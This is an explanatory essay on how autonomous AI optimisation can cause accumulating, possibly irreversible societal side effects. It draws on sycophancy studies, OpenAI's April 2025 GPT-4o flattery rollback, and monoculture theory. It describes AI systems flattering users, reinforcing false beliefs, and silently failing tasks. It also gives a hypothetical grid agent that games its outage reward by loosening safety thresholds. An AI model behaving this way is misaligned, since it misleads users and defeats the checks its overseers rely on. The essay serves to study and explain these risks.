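# Large-scale side effects of autonomous optimisation and why they may be irreversible

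## The argument and the terms it uses

Large-scale side effects of autonomous optimisation are changes that an AI system causes across a whole society while pursuing a goal that doesn't account for them. The subject is part of AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, and draws on economics and research on financial crises. The main worry is that small changes will accumulate until nobody can easily reverse them.

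Suppose an assistant gives advice that is slightly too agreeable. A user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right. A frank friend might say the user had been hard on her, but the assistant says the user's reaction was understandable. One such answer does almost no harm, but a billion people use the assistant, and its advice to all of them is biased in the same direction.

AI assistants do tend to side with their users, or at least those of 2025 did. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of them. The researchers then had 800 people discuss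 a real conflict from their own lives with a model tuned either to flatter or not to. Those who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things.

Those are stated intentions about fairly low-stakes quarrels, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's relationships were worse a year later. It may matter more that participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

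Many people now seek advice of this kind from chatbots. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, equivalent to more than 25 million people nationwide (Pew Research Center, 2026). If flattery led one in a hundred of them to skip one apology a year (an invented rate), about 250,000 apologies would go unmade, and none of these omissions would appear in any statistic.

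### Models, objectives and deployment

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training sets these weights. The makers of an assistant usually train it first to predict text, and then by reward. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In a common version, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and the score estimates that preference. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that a model whose objective is to make people prefer its output can learn to score very highly.

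The objective is the measure that a system is trained to raise, or is instructed to raise while running. It is usually a stand-in for what people want. The makers of the assistant want it to give good advice, but they can only measure which answer a person liked. If people like flattery, as the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did, training on their preferences will tend to make the assistant more flattering, though nobody asked for that.

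A side effect is a change the system causes that its objective does not adequately reward or penalise. In this example, the side effect is that the quarrel stays unresolved, which the objective does not adequately penalise because the sister never rates the answer.

Deployment is the release of a trained model into use. The company runs many copies on its servers, all with the same weights. An update replaces those weights, and a rollback restores the earlier version.

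In autonomous optimisation, a system selects outputs or actions that score well on an objective, without a person reviewing each one first. The term covers both a program that picks the next video and an AI agent that books flights, and it does not imply that the system has plans of its own.

### The six steps

The argument runs as follows, with the agreeable assistant as the example.

1. An optimiser changes things that its objective omits. Training for answers that people like also changes how they judge their own conduct.
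2. A widely deployed system makes the same change in many places, so the effects add up. A thousand human advisers err in different directions, and many of their errors offset one another. A single assistant's lean towards agreement has nothing to offset it.
3. The effects feed back and spread. People who enjoy hearing that they were right come back for more, and their ratings help to train the next version. Their friends and relatives, who now get fewer apologies, adjust as well.
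4. People notice the effects late. Each instance is tiny and looks like ordinary life.
5. By then, undoing the effects is very costly or impossible (two different things, which the discussion of irreversibility separates). A rollback restores the old model. It does not restore a friendship that lapsed in the meantime.
6. A few such effects could be catastrophic. Agreeable advice is a poor candidate. The same pattern in how banks lend, or in whether engineers keep the skills to run a power grid by hand, would be a better one.

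Some of these steps are much easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone disputes the first, since no objective lists everything that matters. The second follows from arithmetic if we assume that the errors point in the same direction. The claims about feedback, late notice and difficult repair are empirical, and any of them can be false for a given effect. For example, an effect might be enormous but so obvious that somebody notices and fixes it.

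Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who accepts the first two steps for a particular effect, and gives each of the remaining four an even chance once the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 6% chance. But the argument needs only a few effects out of a great many to run the full course. If *n* independent side effects each have a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a thousand effects, that chance is 63% if *p* is one in a thousand and about 0.1% if *p* is one in a million. Nobody has measured *p*, and effects that come from the same system are unlikely to be independent, so the formula cannot settle the matter. It does show that the disagreement is almost entirely about how often a side effect gets past the people who would want to stop it.

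Carlini gives some reason to think this happens fairly often. The essay describes millions of small mistakes that add up to massive harm as companies use models across all areas of life. Carlini finds it plausible that a billion dollars of harm could be spread across a few hundred million people. Among 300 million people, that is a little over three dollars each, too little for anyone to hire a lawyer. Complaints, the usual way errors are discovered, may also work badly. People usually tell someone when their job is too hard, but the early 2025 models Carlini describes went ahead and failed without saying so. And if a screening model wrongly rejects someone's application for a flat, the applicant has no way to learn why.

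The main rival view is that most side effects are small, visible and repairable. On this view, users complain, competitors offer something better and developers ship a fix, much as people have corrected the faults of earlier technologies.

This position is more careful than the one Carlini attributes to many people in the industry, which is that nothing bad has happened and faster is better. People who hold the more careful position can accept that optimisers have side effects, and even that these add up, but still deny that the effects grow out of control, stay hidden or persist after a repair.

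### What is new about the scale

Mass products have always had side effects, but the number of people who use the same few AI systems is unusual, and so is the speed at which it grew. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, gives the company's "collective" audience as 1.2 billion weekly users. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT at 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. The comparison is slightly loose because the 2026 figure may cover more than ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News (2026) reported that the count covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex.

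Google is close behind. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Sundar Pichai, who runs both companies, called it the fastest-growing product in Google's history (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, Associated Press). Adding the two figures together would be misleading, because a monthly count runs higher than a weekly one for the same product and many people use both assistants.

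The apps also account for only part of the traffic. Developers build Google's models into their own software, so people can encounter a model without opening the company's app. Rijo reports that the interfaces developers use for this were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, more than four times as many as a year before.

Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30% of US prompts to seven assistants in June 2026. Comscore published no margins of error. ChatGPT's share had fallen from 70% in January, so the market was becoming less lopsided, but two companies still handled four in five of these prompts.

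People have adopted generative AI quickly by historical standards, though how quickly depends on the measure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* reports results from a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming of US adults aged 18 to 64. The share who used generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the same survey for its headline figure of 53% adoption within three years, which is faster than the personal computer or the internet.

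The comparison slightly favours AI because it counts computer adoption from 1981, when a machine cost well over a thousand dollars, and generative AI adoption from 2022, when people could use ChatGPT for free on devices they already owned. Stanford HAI also cites a Microsoft estimate that only 28.3% of people in the US used AI in the second half of 2025. Even this lower figure means tens of millions of people within three years. Some effects, such as changes in how children learn to write, might take longer than that to appear.

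Updates are the least familiar part. A bad habit among doctors spreads from teacher to student over decades, and a mistake in a textbook stays there until the next printing. A company that runs an assistant can change it for everyone on a given plan at about the same time. For example, Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026, free Gemini accounts kept only a model called Flash-Lite and lost access to two others. Google's help pages gave no reason. That one decision changed which models were available to every free user. Paying customers get different models, though, so "a billion users" does not mean a billion people talking to one model.

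Speed of this kind also supports the rival view. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, OpenAI withdrew it within days, faster than any publisher has recalled a textbook.

### Misuse, power-seeking and accidents

Other arguments about AI risk resemble this one and are easily confused with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause. Misuse is the easiest to distinguish, because it involves a person who intends harm, perhaps by writing malware or designing a pathogen, and AI makes the job easier. In the case of the agreeable assistant, everyone may mean well, since the company wants a useful product and the user wants advice. Denying criminals access to AI is a sensible response to misuse, but it would not help the sister.

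Another argument concerns AI systems that seek power. Such systems would gain resources or influence to pursue long-term aims, and might behave well in tests until they could act freely. The six steps don't require this, and could happen with an assistant that has no aim beyond its current answer. Grey and Segerie classify power-seeking as misalignment, their term for AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend, and they put badly specified objectives in the same category. The first of the six steps therefore falls under misalignment, while most of the rest falls under what they call systemic risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". They acknowledge that the categories overlap, and this argument falls under both.

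A single large accident, such as a faulty model blacking out a city, also differs from slow side effects because it has a date, a place and a cause that investigators can look for. Carlini makes the same distinction and is not especially worried about one failure that costs billions, presuming that companies will guard against it. Accidents and slow side effects can combine, however. An outage does more damage in a hospital whose staff have stopped practising without the software, and Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes every other kind of risk worse.

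The sixth step uses the word "catastrophic". Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, across many regions, but still allows eventual recovery. They call it existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Irreversibility and catastrophe need separate evidence, because a catastrophe in this sense can be reversible and some permanent changes, such as a spelling dropping out of use, are trivial. OpenAI and Google each report more users than a tenth of the world's population, which is a little over 800 million people, so they already have reach on that scale. But agreeable answers are far less harmful than the Black Death or the 1918 influenza, which Grey and Segerie give as examples of catastrophe.

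## Side effects: why pursuing one goal changes what the goal leaves out

The first of the six steps is that an optimiser changes things its objective omits. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. Going round the vase takes slightly longer, and the reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over.

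The robot's reward is the same whether the vase is broken or intact, so it will break the vase if that saves even a little time. This can happen even if the robot is neither malicious nor badly built. A designer who thought of the vase beforehand could subtract points for breaking it. But the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalise every disruption of this kind.

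### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change that the objective does not adequately reward or penalise. An objective can include something and still give it too little weight. If the robot loses one point for breaking the vase but gains two for the time this saves, it will still break the vase. Moving the box is an intended effect, because the designers wanted it and the objective rewards it.

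Under this definition, a side effect need not be bad or surprising. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes negative side effects as changes that the user does not expect or want. That description suits a household robot with one owner but is harder to apply to an assistant with a billion users, who expect and want different things.

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction. Many side effects are externalities, and Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harmful externalities. But the two categories only partly overlap. If an assistant flatters a user about a quarrel with a sister, and the user never apologises to her as a result, the harm to the sister is an externality. The user's inflated self-regard is a side effect but not an externality, because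 the user is a party to the transaction. If a shop's software picks music to drive teenagers off the pavement, the harm to them is an externality but not a side effect, because driving them off is the objective.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a test for telling a side effect from a bug. If the effect would still occur with a perfect optimiser, which always finds the highest-scoring behaviour for its objective, the fault lies in the objective and the effect is a side effect. A robot that drops the box because its grip is poor has a bug that better training would fix, but better training would not stop it from breaking a vase that its objective leaves out. Nobody has a perfect optimiser for a language model, so with real assistants the test is a thought experiment and the answer is often a judgement call.

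Reward hacking is harder to separate from side effects. A system hacks its reward when it scores highly without doing what its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might disable its own camera. In the vase case, by contrast, the robot does deliver the box, as its designers intended.

A single action can both game an objective and cause a side effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count but, as a side effect, makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

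### Why the omitted things tend to get worse

Stand-in objectives are common outside AI too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of schools tracking test scores as a stand-in for education and people counting their steps as a stand-in for health. Pursuing a stand-in does not obviously harm what it leaves out, which might equally stay the same or improve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which the things a goal leaves out must get worse. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the optimiser increases those as far as it can.

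One example is a recommender system, a program that orders the posts in a feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. They compete for users' attention and screen space, so the sum of their squares is limited to 100.

An example with two attributes is easy to work out by hand. Let *a* be advertising revenue and *w* community well-being, both measured in arbitrary points and neither below zero. The true value is *a* + *w*, the constraint is *a*² + *w*² ≤ 100, and the objective includes only *a*. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue and high well-being.

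| Stage | Revenue *a* (the objective) | Well-being *w* | True value *a* + *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early gains | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best point | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| Past the best point | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Back to the starting value | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Maximum revenue | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first, revenue and true value rise together, as the optimiser's owner hoped. Beyond 7.07, revenue keeps rising while true value falls. The last step has the worst trade-off, losing 2.8 points of well-being to gain 0.4 points of revenue. The optimiser still takes it because its objective counts only revenue. Someone who watched only the revenue figures would see success throughout.

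Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the goal does not name is at its minimum in that state. If an unnamed attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named one, so the state would not be final.

The second result is that full optimisation ends at or below any given level of value, however low, if an attribute the goal leaves out can fall far enough.

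The second result depends on some strong assumptions:

- More of every attribute is always better, and always uses up some of the shared resources.
- The optimiser pushes the objective to its limit, and nobody changes the objective along the way.
- Among the possible states of the world, those above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this.
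- At least one unnamed attribute has a low enough floor.

How bad the result can get depends on how far well-being can fall. If a regulator kept well-being in the feed from falling below 2.8, the worst result would be 12.4, which is where the feed started. Many real things have floors (a feed's variety cannot fall below zero), so "arbitrarily bad" is best read as a property of the model, and the direction of the drift is the more useful lesson.

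The model's weakest assumption is probably the one about shared resources, because some valuable things help each other. For example, a correct answer usually pleases the person who asked, so training for approval also improves accuracy somewhat. The model applies once the easy ways to improve both have run out and the two begin to compete.

Naming every attribute in the objective would not fully solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything people care about but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. In one example, a restaurant agent's score rises with both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. Some scores of this kind are highest when the agent buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction entirely.

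Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and say this is no evidence about how often training would produce one. They report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that leave out an attribute entirely, although an objective can respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues' work partly answers this criticism.

### Harmful and catastrophic are different

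Results like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, in which value falls below any level you choose, provide no natural threshold between an ordinary loss, such as a broken vase, and a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets that threshold using two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system, and orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want.

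They explain orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. If each cell in a world of a billion cells is filled at random with one of 440 kinds of block, the result will almost certainly have none of the benefits of anyone's work, such as houses or parks. It will still be better than the worst case, because it won't be designed to torment anyone.

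Performance *V* is then η-catastrophic if

*V* ≤ η*V*⊥ + (1 − η)*V*∅

where *V*∅ is the baseline value, *V*⊥ is the orthogonal value and η is a number between 0 and 1. In words, η is the share of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value that the system has travelled. For the vase it is close to zero. In the feed example, suppose that without the optimiser the value would have stayed at 12.4, and that a feed arranged without regard to anyone's wishes would score zero. The fall to 10 then covers about 19% of the distance, which is harmful but a long way from total loss.

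Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also measure losses from a point of no optimisation, but they use the system's starting state. Marklund and colleagues use what would have happened without the system, including any progress people would have made. In their worked example, a small grid world, the baseline is worth about 7.8, of which 3.7 comes from expected future improvement. A system that froze that world in its present state would break nothing and still be almost halfway to orthogonal value. Under this definition, a system can do serious harm by preventing improvement, though nobody can calculate these quantities for a real society.

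### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update is a real case of a widely used assistant acquiring a side effect. OpenAI, which offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT, published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness after launching it in May 2024. In training, OpenAI combined several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them. The relative weight of these signals shaped how the model behaved.

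The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

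The updated model did more than pay compliments. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with those for the old one. Those users seemed to like it.

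Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's release process had no test for it. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague unease, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

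The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April the company began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

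OpenAI's first public explanation of the faulty version, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company did not say how many of them used that version. It admitted relying too heavily on short-term feedback and wrote that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have "unintended side effects".

The A/B tests missed the problem because they relied on users' approval, as the new reward signal did. The reward signal came from users' ratings, and the tests judged the model by users' ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. If users' approval is misleading as a guide for training, it will also be misleading as a test of the result. The testers' impressions were a more independent check, but they were imprecise and easy to overrule.

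The case fits the theory only loosely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model concerns attributes that the objective leaves out, but OpenAI's earlier mix of rewards did restrain flattery. The update changed the balance, which is closer to the wrong trade-offs that Cross and colleagues describe. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

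### When the premise holds and when it fails

Designers can revise an objective to include something they left out. After April 2025, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Such a repair works when somebody has identified the omission, can measure it and gives it roughly the right weight. Marklund and colleagues, in their paper on objectives, agree that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they know about it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

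An imperfect objective does little damage if its errors are small everywhere. Suppose its score for every option is within ε of the true value. The option with the highest score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the objective can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Serious damage comes from a large error on an option the optimiser can reach.

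Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. For three of them, the values in the agent's objective match people's, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth setting makes two trains collide. People value it at zero, but its value in the objective is 1.0, the highest of the four, so the agent chooses it.

People can also correct the objective as they go, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. In the feed example, an operator who checked regularly and stopped pushing revenue at 7.07 would collect the full 14.1 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated correction brings steady improvement if, in each round, the objective names the attributes that yield the most value for the resources they use, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take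 to react. OpenAI roughly met the last condition in April 2025. The first repair came about three days after the release began, but the flattery was conspicuous, and a fainter version might have lasted much longer.

Another objection is that weak optimisation may do no harm. In the feed example it even helps, since all the movement from 2.8 to 7.07 is an improvement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* generalises this as Goldilocks' Law, under which even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can bring some benefit if the system pursues it gently enough. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its earlier version during training or stopping the training early. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign.

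Their main theorem is more pessimistic. It implies that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will almost always cause a catastrophe. But its basic version assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will dislike most of the others, and a trained reward model can learn the pattern. Their extension of the theorem to groups of similar outcomes still assumes that the value of one group gives no information about the value of another.

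How much optimisation is safe depends on the errors in the objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the gap between a measure and the goal behind it in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When the gap follows a bell curve, huge errors almost never occur, and pushing the measure up does little harm. But if huge errors are common enough, a higher score can go with a worse result among the very highest scores.

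This is one reason Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If there are a thousand options and the objective wrongly rates a bad one highest, a system that picks at random from the top tenth has a 1% chance of choosing it, whereas a maximiser always will. However, the quantilizer usually chooses something less good than the best option.

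Mild optimisation is therefore a good defence when large errors are rare and somebody can tell when to stop. The GPT-4o update only partly supports this. OpenAI's change to its mix of rewards was modest by the standards of these theorems and did not cause a catastrophe, but the side effect was still strong enough that the company withdrew the update.

Many side effects are good. Someone who asks an assistant to correct their spelling may become a better speller, though no objective rewarded that. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. This argument is more persuasive for a tidy office than for a situation that is already bad. Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a system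 driving a car on a motorway stops acting, the car will probably crash.

This reply refutes the view that every side effect is damage to prevent. It answers the larger argument only if harmful side effects are rare or come with benefits that outweigh them. Better spelling for one user does not make up for a lost friendship elsewhere. An optimiser also systematically reduces omitted things that compete with its objective for the same resources, as well-being competes with revenue in the feed. For omitted things that don't compete, the balance of good and bad effects is an empirical question that the theorems do little to answer.

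## Scale: when small errors add up instead of cancelling

The second of the six steps is that the effects of a widely deployed system add up. This happens in three ways. A harm that occurs in only one conversation in a thousand occurs many thousands of times a day. Shifts too small for any one person to notice accumulate across many people. And when one system replaces many different advisers, it removes the variety that let their errors cancel out.

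How much small errors multiply and add up depends only on the number of users, but how much they cancel out depends on how alike they are, which is harder to measure and much more disputed.

### Rare harms

Some of the best evidence on rare harms comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations and assess whether each one could leave the user with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

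The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for false beliefs, and another 300,000 in which the user is severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

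The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed signs of a user having acted on a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. At the same scale, those rates would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. The researchers consider them a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chat to say so.

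The rates could also be too high. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe". When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a few false alarms per ten thousand conversations would account for much of the total. There is also no comparison group to show how many of the 76,000 risky conversations AI added. Some of these users would have found a friend or an internet forum to agree with them.

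The risk is concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that the user had acted, or judged someone, against their own values, and those signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to give a thumbs-down for this sort of harm mainly when they have noticed it.

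But training on preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite such harm. The rate of harmful answers did not change much.

The number of bad conversations also depends little on how concentrated the market is. If a hundred small companies shared the same 100 million conversations and their assistants failed at the same rate, there would still be 76,000 bad conversations a day. Breaking up a large provider would not reduce this number, and it would leave a hundred companies to fix the problem instead of one.

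### Small shifts

A small shift affects nearly everyone but seriously harms almost no one. If an assistant's wordiness takes up one minute a day for each of a billion users, together they lose about 1,900 years every day. Whether that total is a serious harm is an ethical question, since no one loses more than a minute a day. Small shifts matter more clearly when an outcome depends on their total. For example, changing the minds of one in a hundred voters can decide a close election, even though it makes little difference to most people's lives.

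An experiment on political persuasion suggests that such shifts may be hard to produce. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. They then randomly assigned them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

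Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

The covert version had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Lack of opportunity was not the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert version as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

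This is good evidence for the rival view that side effects are mostly small. Velez and colleagues were trying to change minds, and an unintended bias would probably be weaker on the same subject. But an assistant can flatter in almost any conversation about the user's own life, not only when basic income comes up. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

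The covert chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. Across a country, much of that movement would cancel out. A bias that pushed everyone the same way by one point would change a million minds in an electorate of 100 million. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose *n* advisers each estimate the same quantity. Each adviser's error has mean *b*, the bias they share, and variance σ². The correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

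To find the variance of the average error, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by *n*²:

Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*, so it shrinks towards nothing as advisers are added. With correlated errors it never falls below ρσ². Another way to express this is the effective number of advisers, meaning the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally reliable:

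*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For a million advisers with a correlation of 0.01, this is 1,000,000 / 10,001, or about 100.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number out of 1,000 | Effective number out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9,901 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between advisers. When ρ is 0.01, going from a thousand advisers to a million adds the equivalent of about nine independent opinions.

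Shared bias is worse, because the expected squared error of the average is *b*² plus the variance above, and *b*² does not depend on *n*. Suppose the advisers judge how much of the blame for a quarrel belongs to the user, and each is typically off by 20 points out of 100. The average of a million unbiased, independent advisers would typically be off by 0.02 points. With a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, it would be off by 2 points. If every adviser is also biased by 5 points in the user's favour, the average will be about 5 points too lenient however many advisers there are.

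Bias and correlation are easy to confuse, but they do damage in different situations. An assistant might be too lenient in some quarrels and too harsh in others, but right on average. Every copy makes the same mistake about a given quarrel, so asking a thousand copies is no better than asking one. But across a billion users with different quarrels, the lenient and harsh mistakes roughly balance. The agreeable assistant's mistakes add up because they are biased. Correlation matters most when many people rely on answers to the same question, such as whether to interview a particular applicant or sell a particular share.

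Cancelling only protects totals and averages, though. If one doctor prescribes too much of a drug and another too little, the average dose may be correct, but both patients are still worse off.

### A better algorithm can make joint decisions worse

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a shared model will work well until conditions change and then fail everywhere at once.

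In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Human evaluators at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

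A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer, so the best possible total is 5. Suppose also that each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the human evaluators and by 0.46 for the more accurate algorithm.

| Both firms use | Chance of ranking the best candidate first | Average total value of the two hires |
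|---|---|---|
| Their own evaluators | 57% | 4.483 |
| The shared algorithm | 60% | 4.472 |

The algorithm is better than the firms' own evaluators at finding the best candidate, but the total quality of the two hires is lower when both firms use it. With separate evaluators, the firm that chooses second assesses the remaining candidates independently and sometimes catches the first firm's mistake. With a shared ranking, it gets the algorithm's second choice, along with any mistakes in the original list. If only one firm went back to its own evaluators, the average quality of its hire would fall from 2.236 to 2.229, so neither firm gains by switching.

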